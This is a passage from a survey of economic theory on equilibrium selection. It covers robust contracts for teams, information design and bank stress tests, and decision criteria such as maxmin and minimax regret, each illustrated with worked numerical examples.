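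She can also form a confidence interval from all the values that the test does not reject. The interval can be for a single parameter or for a counterfactual quantity, such as the probability that a firm would enter if its rival were already in the market.

The universal test has low power in small samples. In simulations where the null was no interaction, it almost never rejected a true null, even at the 5% significance level. When θ₁ and θ₂ were both about −0.48, it detected the interaction in 27% of samples of 50 markets, 76% of samples of 100 and 99% of samples of 200. By the binomial formula, the test that counts markets with two firms would detect the interaction in about 90% of samples of 50 markets. However, that test is built for this kind of symmetric interaction and cannot handle the nuisance parameters and explanatory variables for which Kaido and Zhang designed the universal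 test.

In a second simulation, each firm had an observed characteristic with five possible values. The null was that these characteristics did not affect profits, and the interaction effects were nuisance parameters. When the true coefficients were about 0.53, the test rejected the null in 22% of samples of 50 markets and 91% of samples of 300, even though the larger samples had an average of only 12 markets for each combination of characteristics.

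Kaido and Zhang compared the universal test with a moment-inequality test by Bugni, Canay and Shi. They used samples of 5,000 and 7,500 markets because the moment-inequality test had computational problems in small samples. Neither test was more powerful at every parameter value. The universal test took about 14 seconds without parallel processing. The moment-inequality test, with 500 bootstrap replications, took 112 seconds on 4 processor cores and 42 seconds on 16.

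## Contracts and disclosures designed for the worst equilibrium

A designer who expects adversarial selection, unlike a researcher testing a model, can remove the equilibria she fears. In the entry game she could do this at little cost by promising compensation that no firm would end up claiming, but removing equilibria usually costs more.

### A contract for two workers

An employer has a project for two workers, each of whom can work or shirk. Working costs a worker 1. The project succeeds with probability 1/4 if neither works, 1/2 if one works and 1 if both do. The employer sees only whether the project succeeds, so she can only offer a bonus for success. This is a small case of the model in Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003).

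If the other worker works, a worker with bonus b gets b − 1 from working and b/2 from shirking, so she needs a bonus of at least 2 to work. If the other shirks, she gets b/2 − 1 from working and b/4 from shirking, so she needs at least 4. The second bonus is higher because her effort adds 1/2 to the chance of success when the other works but only 1/4 when the other shirks.

Suppose the employer offers 2 to each. Both working is an equilibrium, and so is both shirking. She can remove the second by offering one worker a trifle more than 4 and the other a trifle more than 2. The first then works whatever the other does, and the second, who can see this, works too. If success is worth 12 to her, her expected profits (ignoring the trifles) are:

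| Bonuses | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3 | 3 |
| **2 to each worker** | 8 | 2 |
| **4 to one worker, none to the other** | 4 | 4 |
| **4 to one worker, 2 to the other** | 6 | 6 |

The maxmin rule picks the last contract, which guarantees the employer 6. Bonuses of 2 each guarantee the employer less than no bonuses, because the project sometimes succeeds by luck and the employer then owes a total of 4 to two people who did nothing. A Bayesian who assigns probability p to the good equilibrium values the contract with bonuses of 2 at 8p + 2(1 − p), and prefers it to the guaranteed 6 if p is above 2/3.

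A cautious employer may also give up on inducing effort. If success is worth V, she can guarantee herself V − 6 by getting both workers to try, or V/4 by offering no bonuses, so she offers none when V is below 8. An employer who trusted her workers to coordinate would offer bonuses of 2 whenever V exceeded 16/3.

### Divide and conquer

The same reasoning applies to any number of workers. In Winter's model the project consists of n tasks, one for each worker. A task certainly succeeds if its worker works and succeeds with probability α if not, and the project needs every task. Let c be the cost of effort. If k of the others work, a worker needs a bonus of at least

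v(k) = c / (αⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹(1 − α))

The employer ranks the workers and offers v(0) to the first, v(1) to the second, and so on up to v(n − 1). Each worker is then willing to work as long as those ranked higher do. Economists call this "divide and conquer".

No cheaper set of bonuses works. To prevent an equilibrium in which everyone shirks, the employer needs at least one worker who would work alone, which requires a bonus of v(0). This worker is even more willing to work when others do. To prevent an equilibrium in which only this worker works, the employer needs a second who would join, which requires a bonus of v(1). The same argument applies to each remaining bonus.

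With α = 1/2 and c = 1, three workers cost 8 + 4 + 2 = 14, whereas 6 would be enough if they could be relied on to coordinate. For five workers the figures are 62 and 10, so insuring against the worst equilibrium can become very expensive as a team grows.

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied a principal who trades separately with many agents, when each trade affects the others. Halac (2024) explains in *Contracting for Coordination*, a lecture on this literature, that adversarial selection costs the principal nothing extra if one agent's participation makes the others less eager to join. The principal pays each agent just enough to join when everyone else has joined, and an agent who expects fewer participants is even more willing to join. The premium arises when one agent's participation makes the others more eager to join, as with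 network goods, exclusive dealing and bank runs.

Divide and conquer also pays identical workers differently. In the two-worker contract, one worker gets twice as much as the other for the same effort. Winter proved that the optimal contract gives every worker a different bonus if and only if each additional worker adds more to the chance of success than the one before. Tiny differences between workers then determine who gets which bonus. In an example from Winter's (2024) lecture, also called *Incentives and Discrimination*, three workers have effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002 and get bonuses of about 8, 4 and 2. The worker with the lowest cost gets the largest bonus because the employer wants to apply the largest multiple to the smallest cost.

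With investors, size can determine the ranking. In an example from Halac's lecture, a firm wants 1 unit of capital from a small investor and 2 from a large one. Its project succeeds with probability x/3 if it raises x, and pays no return if it fails. Both investors can earn 10% elsewhere. If the firm ranks the large investor first, she must be willing to invest alone. The project would then succeed with probability 2/3, so she needs a return of 15%. The small investor then accepts 10%, and the firm pays 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the small investor came first, she would need 30%, and the firm would pay 0.5 in total. The firm therefore gives the large investor the better terms.

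An employer may use such a contract even if she does not expect the worst equilibrium. Suppose she can see who works and pay for effort directly, and that working costs a worker 2 alone but only 1 if both work. Payments of 1 each make joint work an equilibrium, and payments of 2 and 1 make it the only one. Now suppose the employer believes that workers play the equilibrium with the highest potential, where a potential is a single function of everyone's choices that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches. If she pays t₁ and t₂ and the workers start working one after the other, the potential changes by (t₁ − 2) + (t₂ − 1). This change is positive only if t₁ + t₂ is above 3, so this less pessimistic employer also has to spend 3.

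Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, proved a general version. In a large class of games with a potential of this kind (up to a weight for each player), one divide-and-conquer contract is best under every selection rule at least as pessimistic as choosing the highest potential. With two players and two actions, choosing the highest potential is the same as risk dominance. This makes divide and conquer easier to defend, since risk dominance is a much milder assumption than adversarial selection. Under more optimistic rules, the contract may not be best.

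### Private offers

The employer can pay less if the workers do not know each other's bonuses. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) starts with a scheme in which the employer tosses a coin to decide whether worker 1's bonus is 4 or 2, and tells only worker 1 the result. If it is 4, worker 1 works whatever worker 2 does. Worker 2 therefore knows that worker 1 works with probability at least 1/2, so worker 2's own effort adds at least 3/8 on average to the chance of success, and a bonus of 8/3 is enough to make worker 2 work. Worker 1 can infer this, and so works even when the bonus is 2. The expected total of the bonuses is 3 + 8/3, or about 5.67, instead of 6.

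The saving comes from averaging what effort adds to the chance of success. The bonus a worker needs is 1 divided by that addition. A worker who is sure of being first needs 4 and one who is sure of being second needs 2, an average of 3. A worker who is equally likely to be first or second needs only 8/3, because effort then adds 3/8 on average.

To get the full benefit, the employer makes both workers uncertain. She picks a whole number at random from a long range and tosses a coin to decide which worker gets it. The other worker gets the next number, and each sees only their own. A worker with number 1 gets a bonus of 4 and works regardless. A worker with number 2 thinks the other is equally likely to have 1 or 3. The other therefore works with probability at least 1/2, so a bonus of 8/3 is enough. The same is then true of a worker with number 3, and so on up the range, except that a worker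 with the highest possible number gets 2. If the range is long, the employer almost always pays each worker 8/3, or 16/3 in total.

Her guarantee rises from 6 to about 6.67, and a Bayesian now prefers bonuses of 2 each only if she gives the good equilibrium a probability above 7/9. The workers also get equal pay. Halac and colleagues proved more generally that unequal bonuses for identical workers waste money when offers are private.

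If workers can prove to each other what they earn, the method fails and the employer is back to paying 6. Halac and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why many firms forbid staff to discuss pay. They add that if a firm wants to provide incentives as cheaply as possible, forcing it to publish salaries may create inequality instead of removing it. That conclusion applies to a firm that has all the bargaining power and strongly fears the worst equilibrium, and the model leaves out prejudice and other reasons for unequal pay.

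### Disclosure when players encourage one another

A designer who cannot pay the players may still control what they know. In *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020) consider games in which each player chooses whether to act and is more willing to act when others do. As in Wang's villages, such a game always has a smallest equilibrium, which is the worst case for a designer who wants players to act.

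In their main example, two firms decide whether to invest. The state of the economy is good or bad with equal probability, and only the designer will learn which. A firm that does not invest gets 0. A firm that invests gets:

| | Good state, alone | Good state, both invest | Bad state, alone | Bad state, both invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1** | 2 | 5 | −7 | −4 |
| **Firm 2** | 1 | 4 | −8 | −5 |

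The designer commits in advance to a rule for what she will tell each firm, and wants as many firms as possible to invest. If she reveals the state, both invest when it is good and neither does when it is bad, so the expected number of investors is 1. If she reveals nothing, neither invests.

If she can also choose the equilibrium, she does much better. She always tells firm 1 to invest, and she tells firm 2 to invest whenever the state is good and in four-fifths of the bad cases. When firm 2 is told to invest, the state is good with probability 5/9, so its expected payoff from investing alongside firm 1 is 4 × 5/9 − 5 × 4/9 = 0, and it is just willing to invest. Firm 1 expects a small gain. The expected number of investors is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. This policy requires only obedience, meaning that each firm is willing to follow its advice if the other does.

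But if firm 1 expects firm 2 to ignore the advice, investing yields (2 − 7)/2 = −2.5, and firm 2 expects a loss of 3 from investing alone. So there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm invests. The policy that is best in the best case therefore guarantees nothing, which is a worse guarantee than revealing the state would give.

Morris and colleagues add to obedience a stricter condition, sequential obedience. Suppose the designer advises players to act one at a time, in an order that may be random. Each player, without knowing its place in the order, must strictly gain by acting even if only the players before it act. Divide and conquer is the special case in which the order is fixed and everyone knows it. They proved that an outcome can arise in the smallest equilibrium essentially if and only if it satisfies both obedience and sequential obedience, provided there is a state in which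 acting is best for every player whatever the others do.

Suppose the designer wants both firms to invest whenever the state is good and in half of the bad cases. When they invest, the state is then good with probability 2/3. On average firm 1 gets −1 alone and 2 with a partner, and firm 2 gets −2 alone and 1 with a partner. No fixed order works, because whichever firm comes first expects a loss. But let firm 1 come first with probability 2/3:

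- Firm 1: (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 2 = 0
- Firm 2: (1/3) × (−2) + (2/3) × 1 = 0

Both firms just break even. If the designer includes slightly fewer bad cases, both strictly gain, and sequential obedience holds. She can therefore come as close as she likes to an expected 1.5 investors in the worst equilibrium, but she cannot reach it.

To achieve this, she sends numbered messages much like the employer's. In the bad cases she leaves out, she tells both firms that the state is bad. Otherwise she draws a whole number and a random order for the firms, and sends the first firm that number plus 1 and the second firm that number plus 2. With a very small probability, and only when the state is good, she instead sends both firms message 1. She draws the numbers from such a wide range that this is by far the most likely reason for a firm to get message 1. A firm that gets it is almost sure the state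 is good, and invests whatever the other does. A firm with message 2 knows that the other has 1 or 3, and by the calculation above it gains on average from investing even if the other firm invests only when it has message 1. The same reasoning applies to message 3 and each number after it, so every firm with a number invests.

The messages have to be private. If the designer announced publicly that the state was good with probability 2/3, each firm would expect a loss from investing alone, so there would still be an equilibrium in which neither invests. With public announcements only, she has to make firm 1 willing to invest alone, which requires a 7/9 probability that the state is good. She can announce this at most 9/14 of the time, so on average about 1.29 firms invest.

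| Policy | Expected investors, best equilibrium | Expected investors, worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Reveal nothing** | 0 | 0 |
| **Reveal the state** | 1 | 1 |
| **Advice designed for the best equilibrium** | 1.9 | 0 |
| **Public announcement designed for the worst** | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| **Private messages designed for the worst** | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Morris and colleagues also show that if a designer fears that players will share their messages in the way that hurts her most, she can do no better than make a public announcement. In this example, allowing for such sharing lowers her guarantee from 1.5 to 1.29, just as the employer loses her saving when workers compare bonuses.

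When the game has a potential, the optimal policy is easy to find. Set the potential to zero when nobody invests. When both firms invest, it is 2 + 4 = 6 in the good state and −7 − 5 = −12 in the bad one. Under certain conditions, the designer should have everyone invest in all states where the potential from doing so is positive, then add bad states until the average potential reaches zero. She starts with the states that reduce the average least for each unit of benefit to her. Here she can add bad cases with total probability x, where ½ × 6 − 12x = 0, so x = 1/4, or half of all bad cases.

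The optimal policy makes all players do the same thing, even when their costs differ, if two conditions hold. The main condition is that the players are not too different. If a given fraction of them act, the potential must be no higher than that fraction of its value when all act. The designer must also not prefer partial participation too strongly. The best-case policy had firm 1 invest alone in some bad cases, because firm 1 had slightly more incentive to follow the policy than it needed. In the worst case this is a poor use of that spare incentive, since each firm's investment is what persuades the other to invest.

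Mathevet, Perego and Taneva (2020) had earlier solved a version of this example with identical firms. Their policy also makes both firms act alike, which Morris and colleagues consider unsurprising when the firms are identical. It needs far fewer different messages than the general construction, which is a practical advantage because real investors may struggle to follow a chain of reasoning through dozens of numbered messages.

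### Bank stress tests

A bank regulator usually can't send private messages, and investors have information of their own. Inostroza and Pavan (2025) study this problem in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*. A bank has strength θ, and many small investors each have a private signal about it. The bank survives if the share who invest is above 1 − θ. It fails whatever investors do if θ is 0 or less, and survives whatever they do if θ is above 1. In between, it survives if enough investors expect it to. The regulator commits to a test and judges it by the worst rationalizable investor behaviour.

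Their first result is that the regulator loses nothing by using a test after which all investors do the same thing. Starting from any test, the regulator can work out, for each level of the bank's strength and each announcement, whether the bank would survive if investors behaved as badly as they rationally could. It then announces this prediction along with the original result.

The extra announcement is safe, but this needs proof because it changes what investors believe about the bank and about one another's beliefs, which could make some of them more nervous. A prediction of survival rules out exactly the strengths at which the bank would have failed and investors would have lost money, and it leaves the relative odds of the remaining strengths unchanged. Investing therefore looks at least as good as before at every step of an investor's reasoning about the others. Anyone who would have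 invested after the original announcement still does, and that was enough to save the bank in every case that remains. Investing is then the best choice for everyone else too.

Investors who learn that the bank passed can therefore predict one another's actions perfectly, but they must not all learn how strong the bank is. If everyone knew that θ was 0.5, a run would be rational for anyone who expected one. The policy works because some investors are optimistic enough to invest whatever the others do, which persuades less optimistic investors to invest too. Inostroza and Pavan conclude that a stress test should leave no doubt about how the market will respond, without creating a consensus about the bank's health.

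A test usually has to reveal more than this prediction, but a plain pass or fail is enough if investors' signals have the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that higher signals become relatively more likely as the bank gets stronger. No announcement can then change which investors are more optimistic, so in the worst case investors invest if their signal is above some cutoff. If the investor at the cutoff would gain from investing after every detailed announcement, she also gains on average when she hears only "pass", so the regulator can leave out the details.

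Without this property, disclosing details can save banks. In one of Inostroza and Pavan's examples, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 2. Investing is worthwhile if the bank survives with probability at least c, where c is slightly above 1/2. Investors' signals are high or low, but a high signal does not consistently indicate a stronger bank. Suppose the regulator passes every bank with θ above 0. Whatever their signal, investors then think θ is equally likely to be above or below 1. If they expect a run, they put the bank's chance of survival at 1/2, which is less than c, so none of them invest.

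Suppose the regulator also says whether a passing bank's strength is middling (between 5/6 and 7/6) or extreme. If it is extreme, investors with high signals give θ > 1 a probability of 8/15, which is above c in the example, so they invest whatever the others do. Investors with low signals can then infer that the bank will survive with probability at least 11/15, so they invest too. If the strength is middling, low signals are the encouraging ones, so investors with low signals invest whatever the others do and those with high signals follow. In both cases, every bank that could survive does. The regulator needs the extra detail only because she fears the worst equilibrium. If investors simply followed her advice, a pass would be enough. This is an example of the failure of the revelation principle that Whitmeyer studied.

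Even the best pass/fail test does not always pass every bank above some level of strength and fail the rest. Inostroza and Pavan proved that such a threshold is optimal if the value of saving a bank rises fast enough with its strength and investors' signals meet a further condition. If the regulator only wants to minimise the probability of collapse, she can sometimes do better by failing some banks and passing weaker ones. When a test passes a long unbroken range of vulnerable banks, investors with precise signals can become confident that a bank is vulnerable and that other investors know it too. Failing some banks within that range prevents this. A regulator would probably find such a test hard to defend in public.

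### Closing the gap over time

In each of these problems, the designer can get more in some equilibrium than she can guarantee in all of them. The employer can earn a profit of 8 in some equilibrium but can guarantee at most 6.67, and the expected number of investors is 1.9 in some equilibrium, compared with a guaranteed 1.5. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui showed in *Informational Puts* (2023) that this gap can disappear if the designer can release information over time.

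In this model, a large population of identical players can each switch actions only at random moments. Everyone sees how many players are taking each action, and the designer can make public announcements at any time. As before, players are more willing to take an action when more others take it, and in at least one state the designer's preferred action is best for each player whatever the others do.

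Her policy is to stay silent as long as players keep moving to the action she prefers. If too many hold back, she releases a signal that will probably make everyone slightly more optimistic, but has a small chance of making them much more pessimistic. For example, it might raise the probability of the good state from 50% to 51% with probability 95%, and lower it to 31% with probability 5%. The expected probability is still 50%, as Bayes' theorem requires. If players continue to hold back, she releases another such signal.

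The reasoning starts with beliefs just short of the level of optimism at which her preferred action is best whatever the others do. A player who considers holding back knows that if many do so, a signal will follow that will probably raise beliefs to that level, and later players will then all choose the preferred action. Since players want to match those who come later, holding back is a mistake. The same argument then applies to slightly less optimistic beliefs, and so on down, until it reaches beliefs at which players would refuse the action even if they expected everyone else to take it.

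If beliefs start below that point, the designer has to release information at once, in the way most likely to raise them just above it. Waiting makes matters worse because players drift away in the meantime.

Koh and colleagues proved that this policy guarantees the designer, in the limit, as much as she could get by choosing the equilibrium herself. She therefore does not need a theory of selection, because the same policy is best whether she expects the best equilibrium, the worst or any mixture of them. Her threat to release information is also credible. She would not want to risk sending a signal that proved the state was bad, so she uses one that leaves players pessimistic but still persuadable, which lets her policy work equally well afterwards.

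With a very large population, players never hold back and she never has to send a signal. If the population is large but finite, chance delays will occasionally trigger a signal, but the result still holds approximately if beliefs start above the point of refusal.

This does not contradict Morris and colleagues, whose players move once and at the same time. The mechanism also differs from the one in the stress tests, where hesitant investors are persuaded because investors' beliefs differ. Here everyone has the same beliefs, and earlier players are persuaded by what they expect later players to do. The designer must be able to see when players hesitate, and to respond while their choices still matter. The employer with two workers cannot do this, because she learns nothing about their effort until the project has succeeded or failed.

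## When worst-case rules are too cautious

A designer who fears the worst equilibrium can often pay to remove it. The outside policymaker cannot do this, and would normally collect data to reduce her ignorance. But if she follows the maxmin rule, even very good data may not change her decision.

### Savage's ladder

The best-known example comes from Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, which first appeared in 1954. A person is about to use a ladder when it occurs to him that it may be dangerously defective. His payoffs are:

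| | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Buy a new ladder** | −1 | −1 |
| **Use the old one** | −10 | 1 |

Buying a new ladder has the higher guaranteed payoff. Now suppose he can test the old one for free, and the test passes every sound ladder but only one defective ladder in 1,000. If he trusts the test and the ladder is defective, his expected payoff is 0.999 × (−1) + 0.001 × (−10) = −1.009. This is slightly below the −1 he gets by buying a new ladder, so under the maxmin rule he should throw the old one away whatever the test shows. Savage thought this absurd and concluded that the rule was untenable for statistics.

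Savage preferred to apply the worst-case idea to regret, the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same state. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Always buying a new ladder has a regret of 2 if the old one is sound. Trusting the test has a regret of at most 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, so it is the better choice under minimax regret.

The same problem arises in medicine and social policy. Manski points out that a maxmin planner ignores the results of a randomised trial. In common trials with equal-sized groups, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average outcome. But according to Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw.

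### When data leave the answer open

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies a policymaker who decides what share of a population will get a new policy. Her data are normally distributed estimates, but even perfect estimates might not tell her whether the new policy is better. For example, she may have trial results from other countries and know only a limit on how much the effect in her own country can differ from the effects there. The paper proves three uncomfortable results about this problem.

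The earlier trade association example shows how far these results apply to equilibrium selection. The association will raise the probability of joint entry from q to η, which could be anything from q to 1. Policy A will yield 10η and policy B 6 − 4η. The policymaker sees several independent past markets, all with the same q, and can randomise between the policies.

A maxmin policymaker can keep the status quo whatever the data show if the status quo has its worst payoff in a state where it is at least as good as the new policy. No plan can beat the status quo in that state, so no plan can guarantee more than the status quo's lowest payoff. Always keeping the status quo guarantees that payoff. The condition holds automatically if the payoff of the status quo is known, as with the new ladder.

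The condition fails for policies A and B. If B is the status quo, its worst case is η = 1, where A is better. If A is the status quo, its worst case is η = 0, where B is better. The policymaker ignores her data all the same. Let D(q) be the probability that her plan leads her to choose A when the past rate of joint entry is q. Her expected payoff is

30/7 + (η − 3/7)(14D(q) − 4)

As in the case without data, her best guarantee is 30/7, which she gets by always choosing A with probability 2/7. If q is below 3/7, η could be on either side of 3/7, so her payoff falls below 30/7 for some η unless D(q) is exactly 2/7. But D is a polynomial in q, and a polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. If her plan depends only on how many markets had joint entry, she must therefore choose A with probability 2/7 for every count. Even if both firms entered in each of 1,000 past markets,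 so that A is almost certainly worth close to 10 and B close to 2, she chooses B with probability 5/7.

A plan is admissible if no other plan does at least as well in every state and better in some. Statisticians use admissibility as a minimal test to weed out bad plans, but the second result is that every plan passes it in this setting. In the trade association example, a rival plan that chose A more often at some q below 3/7 would do worse if η were below 3/7, and one that chose A less often would do worse if η were above 3/7. A rival that never does worse must therefore have the same D(q) throughout that range, and so everywhere, which means it never does better. Even a plan to choose A only if every past market stayed empty is admissible.

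Montiel Olea and colleagues rely on a similar property of normal data, called bounded completeness. It implies that two plans are practically identical if they have the same average choice at every mean in some open region. The result depends on this property rather than on normality itself, and they give an example with a different kind of noise in which another plan does better than tossing a coin.

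Admissibility is more useful when the data do settle the question. Suppose there is no trade association and the next market has the same q as the last. The lottery with probability 2/7 on A yields 30/7 at every q. The policymaker could instead choose B if the last market was empty, and A with probability 2/3 if both firms entered. This plan also yields 30/7 at q = 3/7, but yields more at every other q. Both plans guarantee 30/7, so a maxmin policymaker is indifferent between them and would pay nothing to see the last market's outcome.

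The third result is that minimax regret may have infinitely many solutions, all of which randomise. In the trade association example with no data, the largest regret from choosing A with probability x is the greater of 6x and 8(1 − x). This is smallest at x = 4/7, where it equals 24/7 (about 3.4). Now suppose she sees one past market. If q is 0, the market is certain to be empty and she learns nothing about η, so after an empty market she must still choose A with probability 4/7. After joint entry, any probability from 4/7 to 1 keeps the largest regret at 24/7, so she can choose A outright or still give B a probability of up to 3/7.

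Montiel Olea and colleagues proved their version for problems in which the set of possible states is convex and symmetric, so that every state has a counterpart with the opposite effects. As in their work on local asymptotics, the part of the effect that data cannot reveal must also be large compared with sampling error. A sharp cut-off, such as adopting the policy whenever the estimate is positive, is then too sensitive to small changes in the estimate, because the true effect could still be large in either direction.

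They compare two optimal rules using numbers based on a real application. The estimate for the nearest country has a standard error of 3.9, and the effect at home may differ from that country's by up to 18.75. Under the first rule, the share of people given the policy rises linearly with the estimate. Under the second, it follows a cumulative normal curve. At an estimate of 18.75, the first rule gives the policy to everyone and the second to about 90%. They favour the first because it randomises least within a natural class of rules.

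That theorem does not cover the entry game, which is not symmetric, but the example shows that the pattern can hold without symmetry. All three problems arise because the data are about q while the payoffs depend on η. Giacomini and Kitagawa's single prior for q deals with the first. Once updated on 1,000 joint entries, that prior gives almost no weight to low values of q, and the policymaker chooses A.

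### Regret and optimism in the two-policy example

Suppose now that η = 1 and the policymaker has no data and must pick one policy outright. The criteria disagree:

| | Worst payoff | Best payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| **Policy B** | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Maxmin picks B. Minimax regret picks A, because B gives her 8 less than A if both firms enter, while A gives her only 6 less than B if neither does. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of the largest regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay if she had to compensate people for her mistakes.

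A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of the worst and best payoffs. If the worst payoff has weight α, A is worth 10(1 − α) and B is worth 6 − 4α, so she chooses A if α is below 2/3. This threshold is equivalent to ε = 1/3 in Gajdos and colleagues' rule, because the payoff at the midpoint of the interval is the average of the best and worst payoffs.

For the employer with two workers, maxmin and minimax regret both choose the robust contract. It earns 6 for certain, so its regret is 2 if the workers would have coordinated under the cheap contract, which would have earned 8. The cheap contract earns 2 in the bad equilibrium, where its regret is 4. If it earned more than 10 in its good equilibrium, minimax regret would favour it instead. Manski notes that the two criteria are equivalent only in special cases, particularly when the best achievable payoff is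 the same in every state.

Savage found minimax regret acceptable only in some cases, roughly when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what other serious options put at risk. This gives the employer some reason to choose the robust contract, where the largest regret is 2 and the other option risks 4. The policymaker has a weaker reason to choose A, where the corresponding figures are 6 and 8.

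### An option that nobody chooses

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can reverse the choice between two others, even if nobody chooses the new one. Suppose the policymaker can also set up a relief fund, policy C, which is worth 9 if neither firm enters and nothing if both do. The regrets become:

| | Both enter | Neither enters | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 0 | 9 | 9 |
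| **Policy B** | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| **Policy C** | 10 | 0 | 10 |

She now chooses B instead of A, even though C ranks last by this criterion. The fund raises the standard for judging A when neither firm enters. Maxmin does not have this defect, because adding an option does not change the worst-case payoffs of the others.

Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Savage compared the reversal to a customer switching from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher has geese. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes such reversals as very widespread under minimax regret.

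Savage replied that nobody claims minimax regret finds the best option. It is a rule of thumb for cases where people cannot say what is best. Savage also thought it natural for a group to reverse its choice when an option is added. A committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck once some members learned that they could have goose. Manski argues that the reversals matter only if they reduce welfare, and that they never lead to a dominated choice when minimax regret has a single solution. That guarantee is less reassuring in problems like the trade association's, where no plan is dominated.

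### Smooth and variational preferences

Other criteria soften the worst case instead of replacing it. In the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, the value of an option f is

V(f) = ∫ φ(E_q[u(f)]) dμ(q)

Here μ is a probability distribution over q and φ (phi) is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the policymaker is a Bayesian. If φ is concave, uncertainty about q lowers the value of options whose payoffs depend on q.

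Suppose μ is uniform on [0, 1] and φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a higher a means more aversion to ambiguity. She chooses A if a is below about 0.31 and B if it is above. At the switching point, she values each policy the same as a sure payoff of about 3.8. As a grows without limit, the criterion approaches maxmin. The model therefore covers every degree of caution, but it requires both the function φ and a prior over selection, which she was trying to avoid.

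Variational preferences do not need a prior. As Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, present them, the value of an option is

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }

The penalty c(p) is zero for at least one distribution and higher for those the decision maker takes less seriously. Maxmin is the case in which c is zero for every distribution in the candidate set and infinite for all others.

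For example, suppose the policymaker's penalty is k(q − ½)², so a larger k penalises values of q away from ½ more heavily. For k of at least 10, A is worth 5 − 25/k and B is worth 4 − 4/k. She chooses A if k is above 21 and B if it is below. Instead of a prior, she has to supply a penalty for every distribution. In practice she would probably choose a formula with a reference point and one number, here ½ and k, both of which affect her decision.

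Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use the penalty to make a decision maker more cautious than maxmin would. They consider someone who has a set of models but fears that none of them is correct. Distributions in the set carry no penalty, and the penalty on others rises with their distance from the nearest model. At η = 0.4, the theory of the entry game implies that B is worth at least 4.4. If the policymaker suspects that η is wrong and applies a penalty of k(q − 0.4)² to higher values of q, B is worth only 4.4 − 4/k. By this standard, someone who applies maxmin to a game's equilibria allows for uncertainty about which equilibrium is played, but not for errors in the model of the game.

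### Ties and far-fetched equilibria

Maxmin can also fail to rank the options. At η = 1, for example, policy A and the relief fund both guarantee 0. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that when both options have unknown payoffs that can be arbitrarily bad, every plan is typically a maxmin plan.

*Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* proposes breaking such ties by the best payoff. The policymaker would choose A, which can yield 10, over the fund, which can yield at most 9. If she compared the second-worst payoffs instead, her choice would depend on how finely she describes the world. With two outcomes, the second-worst payoffs are 10 for A and 9 for the fund, so she would choose A. If she splits "neither enters" into rainy and dry years, A's payoffs are 0, 0 and 10 and the fund's are 0, 9 and 9. She would then choose the fund, even though the weather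 doesn't affect the payoffs.

The paper derives the rule from three conditions:

- An option that is at least as good in every state is never ranked lower.
- The names of the states do not matter.
- Splitting a state in an irrelevant way changes nothing.

Every rule that satisfies all three, including Hurwicz's, depends only on the worst and best payoffs. Among those that never contradict maxmin, MINthenMAX breaks the most ties.

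MINthenMAX is a limited remedy. The second condition prevents the policymaker from using any information about the odds, such as the limit η. The best payoff matters only if the worst payoffs are exactly equal, so if the fund guaranteed 0.01 she would choose it however much A might yield. The rule also leaves some simple games without an equilibrium when the players themselves follow it, whereas maxmin players always have one if they can randomise.

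A more serious weakness is that one implausible equilibrium can determine the choice. At η = 1, A's guarantee is 0 only because the firms might never enter. If the policymaker could rule out values of q below l, A would guarantee 10l, and she would choose it if l were above 0.2. Her decision therefore depends on whether she can rule out joint entry in fewer than one case in five, even if she thinks this extremely unlikely. Opocher observes that the worst cases in statistical work on policy choice are often degenerate distributions that would be implausible in many applications.

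Minimax regret shares this weakness. Savage imagined an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that American cars would no longer use internal combustion engines by 1970. Almost anyone would have bet against it, but someone following minimax regret would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet.

### Narrowing the set or accepting the caution

One response to excessive caution is to leave implausible possibilities out of the candidate set. Savage suggested reading minimax regret as a compromise within a group, where each member's opinion replaces a state. The group might be all the specialists in a field, and the person applying the rule may leave out opinions that almost all of them would consider absurd. A policymaker could exclude implausible equilibria in the same way. The guarantee then holds only if she was right to exclude them, and she has no formula for when to stop excluding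 them. Contamination sets apply the same idea more gradually.

Another reply is that caution may be appropriate when a loss cannot be undone. Suppose the firms in a market either always enter or never do, and the policymaker has to plan for ten years. If her first choice is final, B guarantees a total of 20 and A guarantees 0. If she can switch after a year, she can start with B and move to A if the firms enter, which yields 2 + 9 × 10 = 92 if they enter and 60 if they do not. She can then follow the maxmin rule and still move to A when A is better, because she sees in the first year whether the firms enter.

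This suggests that maxmin is easier to defend for final decisions, which leave no chance to learn from a mistake. But the size of a loss alone doesn't justify maxmin, because the −10 for falling off a ladder already reflects how bad the injury is, and a Bayesian takes it into account too. The reply also doesn't help in Savage's example, where the person can test the ladder before he climbs it.

### When the candidate set is an estimate

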